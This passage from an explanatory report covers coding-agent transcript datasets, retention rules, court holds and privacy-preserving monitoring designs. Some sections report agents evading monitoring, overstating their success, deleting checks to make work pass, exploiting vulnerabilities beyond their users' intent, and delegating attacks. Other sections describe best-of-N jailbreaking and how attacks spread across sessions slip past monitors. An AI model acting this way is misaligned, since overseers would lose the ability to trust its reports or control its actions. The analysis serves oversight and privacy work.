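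Two research teams have published large collections of other people's sessions. SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, contains the public logs of Entire users and supplied part of the data for Tang and colleagues' study of misalignment. *AgentLogs*, by Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), covers GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which works in a temporary environment on GitHub instead of on the developer's machine.

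| | SWE-chat | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 in April 2026, almost 18,000 in September | 549,239 in version 0.2, collected in July 2026 |
| Repositories | 205 in April 2026, 707 in September | 35,810 in version 0.2 |
| Did developers opt in? | Yes, to public logging with Entire | No |
| Screening for secrets | TruffleHog | None described |
| Screening for personal data | Name recognition and patterns, using Microsoft's Presidio | User table limited to IDs and usernames |
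| Release conditions | Only repositories whose licences allow redistribution | Anyone may reuse the data with attribution (CC BY 4.0) |

#### SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues base their ethical argument on the developers' choice to install a logging tool and push the logs to a public branch. Stanford's ethics board reviewed the study and found it exempt. The developers' choice is reasonable consent to being visible, although people who installed a tool to keep track of their own code may not have expected to become research subjects. They also couldn't consent for customers whose names were in their files.

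Baumann and colleagues describe removing personal data from every user prompt and assistant reply, but they don't mention tool output, which is an important gap. If the developer had published the online-shop session, this screening might have missed the password and Ingrid Solheim's details, which came from tool output. Even if TruffleHog had scanned the tool output, it probably wouldn't have recognised the password.

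The data has helped show how developers work with coding agents. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history), while in 25% the developer wrote all of it. About 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit. According to an automated code checker, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for those written by people. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in half.

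Other researchers have used SWE-chat to study oversight. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%.

The sample is biased. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and sessions may be missing if the developer abandoned the agent's work. Claude Code's share also fell from 85% in Baumann and colleagues' April version to 69% in September, so differences between the versions don't necessarily mean that agents have changed.

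#### AgentLogs

Version 0.2 of Richards and colleagues' dataset covers 1.8 million public repositories with more than ten stars (GitHub's version of a like), about 2% of which had used the agent. It contains 64 million log entries, about 117 per session, with prompts, tool calls and some of the agent's reasoning. Because the dataset doesn't depend on volunteers, it avoids the bias towards people who choose to log their work. The paper mainly presents the data and proposes questions for others to study, such as how agents respond to reviewers' comments.

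Richards and colleagues argue that collecting the logs was ethical because the logs were already public. They used an undocumented GitHub interface, but argue that GitHub's policies allow any method of obtaining publicly available data. They also stayed within GitHub's rate limits.

But GitHub's permission doesn't mean the developers agreed, and the data was only partly public already. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains more detail than GitHub's website currently displays, so a developer who checked her session's page wouldn't have seen everything the dataset includes. Developers can also assign tasks from tools such as Slack and Jira, where they may not realise their words will end up in a public log.

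Neither the paper nor the dataset's description by Richards and colleagues mentions screening the log text for secrets. If users had pasted credentials into prompts at the same rate as in the CAI sessions, about 2,500 AgentLogs sessions would contain one. The number could be far lower, because a cloud agent doesn't normally see the files on a developer's own machine. Even so, scanning the logs before release would have taken little effort compared with collecting them.

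SWE-chat is the better model for publishing transcripts, mainly because the developers chose to make their logs public and the researchers tried to clean them. It would be considerably safer if the cleaning clearly covered tool output. AgentLogs gives a more representative picture of one agent, and its researchers could have kept most of that advantage while screening the text and letting repository owners object before publication.

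### What to do after a leak

If the developer finds she has sent or published the database password, she should have it revoked before she tries to delete the transcript. Deletion can take days and may miss copies, but once the password is revoked, nobody can use it from any copy. Rahman and colleagues describe "zombie leaks", in which a credential still works after the repository that exposed it has been deleted or made private.

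The shop can then work through the leak in this order:

1. **Revoke the password and issue a new one.** If this would take the shop offline, it can set up the replacement first, but should do so within minutes.
2. **Check how anyone has used the old password.** The database's access logs should go back to the moment of the leak, not just to its discovery.
3. **Remove the transcript.** The shop should ask the vendor to delete the bundle, giving the session's ID, or take down the public copy. If the transcript is in a code repository, deleting the latest version leaves it in the project's history.
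4. **Deal with the personal data.** Under the GDPR, the shop must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to Ingrid Solheim is high, it must also tell her.
5. **Fix the redaction.** The developer should add the missed format to the scanner's rules, then scan older transcripts again, because the same gap has probably let other secrets through.

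## Setting how long transcripts are kept

Redaction misses some sensitive data, so a stored transcript remains a risk until someone deletes it. If the shop's database password slips through in a feedback bundle, it could leak at any time while the vendor keeps the bundle, whether that is 30 days or five years. But deleting a transcript too early may destroy the only evidence of what an agent did.

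### What each purpose needs

The reasons for keeping a transcript call for very different retention periods:

| Reason for keeping it | How long that plausibly takes |
|---|---|
| Checking the session for misbehaviour | Minutes to a day, if a monitor does it |
| Linking it to related sessions | Days to weeks |
| Reproducing a reported fault | Until the repair works, often weeks or months |
| Investigating a flagged session | Until the investigation ends |
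| Finding misbehaviour that everyone missed | Months, with no clear limit |
| Meeting a legal duty | Whatever the law or the court requires |

Vendors that store customers' sessions mostly rely on the second reason, because an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

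Faults can also take months to trace. The Codex slowdown that Fitch investigated began in October 2025, and he found the cause in January. But transcripts become less useful for debugging as they age, because engineers can't rerun a session under the same conditions once the vendor has retired the model or changed the tool.

The risk from a breach grows with the retention period. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes everything it stores. A session kept for 30 days then has about a one in 600 chance of being exposed. At six months the chance is about one in 100, and at five years about one in ten. The 2% is invented, but the proportions roughly hold for any small annual risk.

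Courts can demand any transcripts that still exist. The vendor may also find new uses for them, and if its terms change, stored transcripts could end up in a training set.

### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The law doesn't set a number of days, so the controller has to choose a period, or at least criteria for one, and tell people what it is.

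The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle to debugging in *Digi* (2022). After a server fault in 2018, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied customers' data into a test database and didn't delete it afterwards. In 2019, a hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people. The court held that making a copy to fix errors could be compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, but that Digi couldn't keep the copy for longer than the tests and repairs required. A feedback bundle is a similar copy. A vendor that fixes the fault within weeks will have trouble justifying keeping the bundle for five years unless it has another purpose with its own legal ground.

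People can also ask a controller to erase their data, for example because the controller no longer needs it or because they have withdrawn consent. The controller must act without undue delay and normally has to answer within a month. It can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, among other exceptions.

Suppose Ingrid Solheim asks the shop to erase her data. The shop may have to keep her order for tax purposes, but that doesn't justify keeping her name in a debugging transcript. The shop would have to search its own logs and tell its vendor to delete the vendor's copy. A search for her email address should find the plain-text copies, though the vendor might not offer a way to search.

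With a 30-day retention period, nearly every ordinary transcript that existed when she asked will have been deleted automatically by the time the answer is due. The feedback bundles, flagged sessions and logs on developers' laptops would still need a search.

### The 84-day gap

Anthropic's break-ins show how slow discovery can be. The earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026 took place in April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic began its review on July 23, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The review therefore began 84 to 113 days after the incident, depending on when in April it happened.

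The fourth incident took longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says it happened in January and was discovered in August, between 182 and 242 days later.

| Retention period | Earliest July-disclosed incident (84 to 113 days) | Fourth incident (182 to 242 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Lost | Lost |
| 90 days | Depends on the exact date | Lost |
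| Six months | Kept | Lost |
| One year | Kept | Kept |

Vendors have good reason to keep their own evaluation runs for at least a year. These runs contain few real people's details, and deleting them early would have hidden serious misbehaviour.

It doesn't justify keeping customers' sessions for six months. Those sessions contain working passwords and information about people like Solheim, so storing them intrudes far more on privacy. Anthropic also found all three incidents within about a day once it started looking, so the delay came mainly from a lack of review. A vendor that checks every session within a week can keep its logs for a much shorter time. If it keeps them longer instead of reviewing them sooner, its customers bear the risk of its slow review.

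The argument also sets no upper limit on retention. The April incident would support keeping transcripts for four months, and the January incident for eight. An incident may never be discovered if its transcripts are deleted first, so the known delays probably understate the real ones, and no retention period would be long enough to catch every incident.

A vendor can keep some of the benefit of long retention by storing a minimal record for longer than the full transcript. Anthropic, for example, would have needed only network addresses and times to work out in July which organisation to warn about the April break-in.

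### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Most customers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Those organisations could keep zero retention for older models, but had to set up a separate workspace or cloud subscription for the new ones.

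#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Its examples included state-sponsored espionage, data extortion campaigns, and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic later added that criminals had stolen enterprise customers' credentials, which helps explain why it wanted to monitor even customers it trusted.

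These examples justify keeping data for some time, but not 30 days in particular. A script can send hundreds of variations in an afternoon, so a vendor could detect best-of-N jailbreaking with a day's storage, but an espionage campaign might last for months. Storing data for 30 days helps only if the automated review detects the problem within that time. A 30-day log would no longer have had the records of the April break-in.

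#### The objections

Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis made the strongest early criticism. Companies had chosen Bedrock because Amazon promised that model providers would never see their data. For the new models, Bedrock offered only one setting, `provider_data_share`, under which Anthropic kept data for 30 days and humans might review it.

Farris also noted that Amazon warned that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic promised on its help page that the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. He suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the data where Amazon stored it. Either way, a customer would have to add Anthropic to its list of subprocessors (companies that handle data for its processor), amend its contracts and reconsider its legal ground for each use. He also worried that US authorities could demand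 the data from Anthropic.

He also complained about the launch. Anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a whole AWS account with one command, and the change appeared in a different log from the one most security tools monitored. Amazon published the command at launch but didn't publish instructions for blocking it until later, so security teams had no time to prepare.

One user in Germany called the rule a "deal breaker", according to InfoQ's collection of reactions in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Another user there had health data and a US health-privacy contract with Amazon, but none with Anthropic. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models.

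On June 12, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models for all users because of a US export control directive. The models left Bedrock three days after the dispute began, but an account that had enabled sharing kept that setting until someone changed it. Fable 5 has since returned to general availability.

#### The compromise

Anthropic held its position through the summer. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules, but called the rule essential. OpenAI didn't adopt one, and that month it previewed a system meant to detect patterns across sessions while preserving zero data retention (ZDR).

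On September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a storage option that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Many regulated firms had told it that strict rules govern who may see material such as legal advice or drug-safety reports, and that they must notify their own customers and update contracts each time another company holds their data.

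Willing called this a reversal. That is true of where the data is stored, but The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explained that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Anthropic still maintains that effective monitoring needs data from "a meaningful period of time", without specifying the period. It also temporarily restored ZDR for selected customers. If it could do without their stored logs for several months, 30-day retention was probably less essential for them than it had argued in August. Anthropic may simply have judged these customers low-risk, or accepted more risk to keep their business.

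#### The terms in December 2026

The customer-held system entered public beta in November. The 30-day rule remains the default for what Anthropic now calls Covered Models, which are the 5, 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still offers temporary ZDR on the Fable models to eligible customers, for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets out several other periods:

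| What Anthropic holds | How long |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs from Covered Models | 30 days, unless an exception applies |
| Sessions that its safety systems flag | Up to 2 years, even under ZDR |
| Local Claude Code transcripts available through the Compliance API | 6 years by default |
| The same transcripts, if the organisation has set a finite retention period | That period |
| The same transcripts, if the session is under ZDR | Not captured |

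The six-year default is easy to miss. The Compliance API lets an employer retrieve its staff's sessions for audits and lawsuits, and Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes its extension to coding sessions, in beta for Claude Enterprise customers. If the online shop used that plan and assumed that Anthropic deleted everything after 30 days, it could be wrong by almost six years. **An Enterprise administrator should set a finite retention period instead of relying on the default.**

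Anthropic has also widened the exception to its 30-day deletion rule. In June, the exception covered data that was part of a safety investigation. The later *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires only an automated flag. The current list of Covered Models still refers to a safety investigation, so a customer should ask which version applies to its contract.

### When a court stops the deletion

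A vendor that has promised to delete data may still have to keep it. Under US law, a company involved in a lawsuit, or one that reasonably expects to be, must suspend its routine deletion of relevant material, which is called a legal hold. A court can also order a company to preserve specific data, as one did with OpenAI in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers.

| Date | What the court did |
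|---|---|
| May 13, 2025 | Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete |
| June 26, 2025 | District Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's objection |
| October 9, 2025 | Wang ended the general duty to preserve new logs, with effect from September 26 |
| November 7, 2025 | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations |
| January 5, 2026 | Stein upheld that order |

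The preservation order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. It applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), so it probably covered many coding sessions run through the API. After the general duty to preserve chats ended, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case.

The 20 million conversations came from a sample covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that almost none of them were relevant to the lawsuit and offered to search for those that were first. Stein ruled that Wang didn't have to choose the least intrusive method. He also gave weight to the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the order restricting who could see the logs. Those protections would be weaker for coding transcripts, which are harder to de-identify.

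The preservation order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR protects transcripts from a court order much better than a promise to delete them after 30 days, because a vendor can't hand over what it never stored. But even under ZDR, vendors reserve the right to keep data when the law requires it.

The shop could face a hold too. If a client threatens to sue over leaked code, the shop has to stop deleting transcripts relevant to the dispute. It can normally defend earlier deletions made under a routine schedule, but it would be in serious trouble if it adopted that schedule after the threat.

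A US litigation hold can conflict with an erasure request in Europe. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a US court order doesn't qualify. A vendor would have to rely on the separate exception for legal claims and keep only the data the case needs.

### The AI Act's six-month logs

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for at least six months, but vendors of most coding agents would be wrong to cite it as a reason to store transcripts.

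The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

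The original start date for most of these systems was August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent that fixes a shop's database test isn't a high-risk system under the Act. But the Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so if the shop used a model to score its developers from their transcripts, the scoring system would probably qualify and need its own logs. Even then, the Act requires a record of relevant events, which a company could often provide without keeping whole conversations.

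Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a minimum of five years for keeping that documentation. This would justify keeping the record of a break-in for a long time, but not the transcripts of millions of ordinary sessions.

### A schedule with separate periods

A single retention period will be too long for most transcripts or too short for the few that matter. The following schedule is a reasonable starting point for a vendor:

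| Record | Keep for | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts of customers' sessions | At most 30 days, or not at all under ZDR | Delete automatically |
| Flagged sessions | 30 days for review | Delete false alarms; keep confirmed cases until 6 months after they close, up to 2 years in total |
| Feedback bundles | Until 30 days after the repair, up to 6 months in total | Delete, or ask the user for an extension |
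| Statistics linked to an account: times, tool names, network addresses, monitor scores | 6 months | Delete or combine into totals |
| Totals that identify nobody | As long as they are useful | Review now and then |

The raw period is a ceiling. A vendor that finds it can link related sessions within ten days should delete after ten.

Flagged sessions need their own review deadline because most flags are false alarms. In the earlier example, the filter flags 2% of sessions, and only one in 250 of those flagged contains misbehaviour. If the vendor kept every flagged session for two years, it would hold as many sessions as it handles in almost 15 days, about half as many as in the 30-day store of raw transcripts.

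Six months is enough for most feedback bundles. It would have covered the Codex slowdown, and Anthropic already uses this limit for transcripts that users share after its survey. Deleting a bundle 30 days after the fix leaves time to check that the fix worked.

The account-linked statistics are the limited record that would help if a problem were discovered late. They are still personal data, so the vendor needs a legal ground for keeping them and must include them when it answers an erasure request. Vendors tend to treat such data more loosely than transcripts. For example, Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR).

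Every period in the table includes time in backups. If the vendor deletes a transcript after 30 days but keeps it in backups for another 35, the retention period is 65 days. A legal hold should pause deletion only for the records it covers, and someone has to be responsible for restarting deletion when the hold ends.

Suppose the developer ran her session and sent a feedback bundle on June 1, and the vendor fixed the fault on June 20. Under this schedule, the vendor would delete the ordinary transcript by July 1 and the bundle by July 20. From then until December 1, it could still see when the agent had run and which tools it had used, but it would no longer have the database password or Ingrid Solheim's address.

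## Monitoring transcripts without vendor staff reading them

A retention period limits how long a vendor keeps a transcript, but not who can read it. Vendors use four main designs to limit staff access. They can restrict which employees may open transcripts, show analysts only summaries of many sessions, have a monitor check each request and then discard it, or have a monitor search records that the customer stores. Under all four, the vendor's computers still process the shop's database password and Ingrid Solheim's address.

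### A few reviewers and a log of what they open

Anthropic's 30-day rule for its Covered Models comes with limits on access. By default, Anthropic says, none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps under the rule. A review typically goes like this:

1. An automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful.
2. One of a small set of approved reviewers opens it through a controlled route.
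3. The system records the access in a log that reviewers can't suppress or change.
4. The reviewer confirms the misuse or dismisses the flag.

One common way to make a log tamper-evident uses a hash, a short code computed from data that changes whenever the data does. The hash of each entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is the hash function, eᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. If a reviewer erased the record of having opened the online-shop session, none of the later hashes would match. The vendor could still recompute the whole chain, so a customer or auditor needs to hold a recent hash to compare it with.

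An access log discourages snooping but doesn't prevent it, and has little effect if nobody outside the review team reads it. Eligible organisations can get access logs from Anthropic and add their own encryption keys. A customer that controls the key can normally withdraw it, which makes the stored data unreadable.

The main advantage of this design is that someone sees the actual session. If a monitor flags the shop's developer because her agent printed a password, a reviewer can quickly tell that the agent was repairing a test. But the reviewer also sees the password and Solheim's address.

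OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Safety Retention, under which its staff may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI uses it only for specific customers and models, when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and tells the customer in writing beforehand.

### Summaries that hide individuals

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to study how people use Claude without having analysts read their conversations. It works in five steps:

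1. A Claude model reads each conversation and describes features such as the task, leaving out identifying details.
2. An algorithm groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information before analysts see them.

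The online-shop session might become "fixing a failing database test" and end up in a group about test settings. An analyst would not see the password or the customer.

Anthropic also used Clio for safety work and found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Acting on such a finding requires authorised staff to be able to trace a group back to its accounts, so the safety use gives users less privacy than the research use. Clio excluded some organisations with zero data retention (ZDR).

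Clio's protection depends on a model following its instructions to omit details. The minimum group size also protects businesses less well than individuals. Transcripts from forty developers at one company could easily form their own group, and the group's summary might describe the company's unreleased product. For business accounts, a vendor should count organisations towards the minimum rather than individual users.

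Differential privacy replaces these judgements with a mathematical limit. An analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The usual method is to add random noise to a count. If each person can add at most 1 to the count, ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

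Urania (2025), by Google researchers, applies differential privacy to Clio's approach. It groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, then picks keywords for each group from noisy counts. A language model that sees only the keywords writes each group's summary.

Later that year, Google described a related system in which a language model turns individual records into structured summaries inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines a TEE as an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only for computation, which protects the data even if the operating system is compromised. Google built the system on technology it had first used to discover new words typed on its Gboard keyboard, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025). The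 analysis software is open source, so outsiders can inspect what it does with the data.

Differentially private summaries can estimate well how often common problems occur. If 1,000 users' agents overstated their success last month, noise of plus or minus 1.4 hardly matters. But if a single agent broke into another company's systems, the published count could easily be 0 or 3. Better engineering won't fix this, because differential privacy guarantees that one person's data has little effect on the result. A vendor therefore needs another method to find a single break-in.

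### Judging each request and discarding it

Under ordinary ZDR, a monitor checks each request while the model is handling it and either blocks it or lets it through. The vendor doesn't store the text afterwards but may keep the verdict. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, the company, which runs AI models inside TEEs, keeps violation flags and conversation IDs from its chat service's safety checks but not the content checked.

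This design suits coding agents better than many other uses. Codex resends the conversation history with every model call, so the last request in the online-shop session contains the developer's instruction, the commands and the test results. A monitor reading that request could detect that the agent had deleted a check and then claimed success. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. A monitor could often detect that from a single request too, unless Codex had already condensed the part of the history with the instruction.

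The monitor can miss an attack spread over several sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user has two separate conversations, one about a flaw in software that a company runs, the other about remote access and which security tools would notice it. Either conversation alone looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack.

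Keeping the verdicts solves part of this problem. Suppose a monitor blocks 99% of harmful requests, and an attacker sends 200 variations of one. There is an 87% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But the vendor would have a record of about 198 blocked requests from the same account, which is enough to suspend it without storing any of the attacker's text. This method wouldn't help if the monitor flagged nothing, as might happen in Houze's example.

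Discarding the text also means that nobody can check whether the monitor's flags were justified, and that a vendor can't search old sessions for a kind of misbehaviour it learns about later. Anthropic found its break-ins months after they happened because it still had the transcripts.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing

A system has to store some information about events to connect them across sessions, as Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer to keep that information in the customer's own storage.

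Anthropic's system is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Pogorelec describes the version that entered public beta in November:

1. The customer's own cloud storage receives the prompts and responses. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
2. An automated monitor looks for suspicious patterns across requests. These include agents exceeding their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database.
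3. If the monitor finds such a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case from its storage or through an API, and investigates.

Anthropic says the monitor also looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, Amazon or Google runs the monitor and keeps all the data within its own environment.

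OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in August and began rolling it out to API customers on September 22. The consultancy Convective explains the details of OpenAI's implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them earlier.
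3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | The customer's Amazon or Google storage | The customer's Amazon or Azure storage |
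| Who holds the keys? | The customer, if it opts in | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the records |
| What does the monitor read? | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions, including stored ones |
| What does the customer receive? | A Safety Case | The full alert |
| What do the vendor's staff receive? | Anthropic mentions no signal to its own staff | Category and severity |
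| Who investigates? | The customer | The customer; OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules |
| What are the main exceptions? | Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review |

The exceptions for EFS are easy to overlook. If an administrator sets up customer storage but doesn't choose fully automated review, Anthropic's staff may still be able to look at a flagged conversation.

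Anthropic hasn't said how long its rolling window is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the length affects how much an attacker could hide by spreading the work out over time.

PSP appears to store less than EFS because it saves only selected interactions. This is better for privacy but could weaken detection. If the classifier refers neither of the conversations in Houze's example, and the sampling rule picks a hypothetical 10% of interactions at random, the chance of storing both is only 1%. OpenAI may well set its classifier to refer anything faintly relevant to hacking, which would improve detection but also increase storage.

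OpenAI can also declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after notifying that customer in writing. Under Private Retention, it then stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes the content from human review unless the law requires it. Safety Retention is the stricter alternative.

Neither EFS nor PSP helps a developer who uses a personal account, because EFS is for organisations and PSP is for eligible API and enterprise customers.

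### How many innocent sessions a monitor flags

Misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent sessions. Anthropic's July review found misbehaviour in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501. The rate in customers' sessions may be very different, because the reviewed runs tested hacking skills without the usual safeguards.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. A million sessions contain about 43 bad ones, and the monitor catches 38 of them. It also flags about 1,000 innocent sessions. **About 96% of the flagged sessions that a person opens are therefore innocent.**

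| Assumptions | True flags per million sessions | False flags | Share of flags that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 38 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Misbehaviour is ten times rarer | 4 | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| The monitor wrongly flags only 0.01% | 38 | 100 | 72% |
| A second monitor passes on 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 34 | 50 | 59% |

For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in 26,000. A second automated check is probably the easiest improvement. In the example, it means people open 950 fewer innocent sessions but miss four more bad ones.

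Under restricted review, the vendor's staff open those innocent sessions, each of which may contain a password or a customer's name, while under EFS or PSP the customer's own staff open them. Anthropic reports that many regulated companies want to do this review themselves because their reviewers already have the training and clearance.

A small company gains less from the change. If the online shop has 10,000 sessions a month, the monitor produces about ten false alarms a month and one true alarm every two or three months, or typically about 26 false alarms for each true one. Whoever handles the alerts may stop reading them carefully before a real one arrives. A bank has a security team to review alerts, but the shop may have only the developer, whose own sessions are among those being monitored.

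Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview gives error rates. A customer that has to investigate every alert should ask for these rates, and for the number of alerts similar customers receive, before agreeing.

### What customer-held storage leaves unsolved

Willing quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS provides "complete privacy", the same as a ZDR policy, while still being state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. If the system works as Anthropic describes, the claim is largely true of the customer's privacy from Anthropic. It is less true for the developer, because her employer stores her prompts and receives alerts about her sessions, whereas perhaps nobody kept her prompts under ordinary ZDR.

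Convective observes that a customer using PSP keeps up to 30 days of encrypted AI interactions in its own storage, so its access controls and retention policy must now cover them. Legal holds and erasure requests would apply to those records too.

#### The vendor can't study what it can't read

If the monitor wrongly flags every agent that repairs a database test, Anthropic will find out only if customers complain. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use the stored data to train its models or its classifiers, so the monitor doesn't improve from this traffic. A Safety Case leaves out the conversation, so it also wouldn't help engineers work out why an agent deleted a check.

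OpenAI responds that customers can choose to share relevant information to appeal a decision, explain legitimate activity or help with an investigation. This is reasonable for individual disputes, but it brings back the selection bias of user reports. Gogia adds that PSP detects misuse and isn't meant to be a forensic record, and that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Vendors can still study their own evaluation runs and the consumer sessions they already store, but these may not show failures that are specific to, for example, a bank's agents.

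This limit matters less for debugging than for catching misbehaviour that customers don't notice. OpenAI and Anthropic relied mostly on volunteered reports, telemetry and evaluations to find the faults that users noticed, but someone at the vendor might recognise a pattern of misbehaviour that no single customer has seen before.

#### The customer may be the one misusing the model

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. Anthropic emphasises such cases, including stolen credentials and agents that act destructively on their own. A company whose key has been stolen wants to know and can revoke the key faster than the vendor can investigate.

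EFS makes no sense when the company using it is running the attack. As Anthropic describes the system, the company's own staff would receive the evidence and could ignore it. They would also learn which of their activities trigger an alert.

OpenAI handles this problem better because it receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide on enforcement. But it can't read the underlying content, so it may have to risk either suspending an innocent customer or believing a guilty one. It could switch the customer to Safety Retention and have staff review the flagged content, but it would have to notify the customer in writing, and an attacker could then stop or go elsewhere.

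Both companies can also limit the danger by choosing which organisations to approve for these arrangements. This screening should keep out most anonymous attackers, and the checks on individual requests continue to run. Screening works less well against a real company that has a dishonest owner or turns to misuse after approval. For a vendor seriously worried about such customers, keeping the ability to act seems worth the modest loss of privacy from receiving a category and severity. Anthropic should explain whether EFS gives it anything equivalent.

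#### Outsiders have to trust the design

A customer can inspect its own storage, but it can't easily see what the vendor's monitor does with the text after reading it. The Next Web objected in August that outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's claim to trace patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and verification the hard part.

Remote attestation could help. It lets a TEE prove which program it is running:

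1. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
2. The customer's software compares that hash with the hash of the published program.
3. If they match, the customer's software sends the data, encrypted so that only that program can read it.

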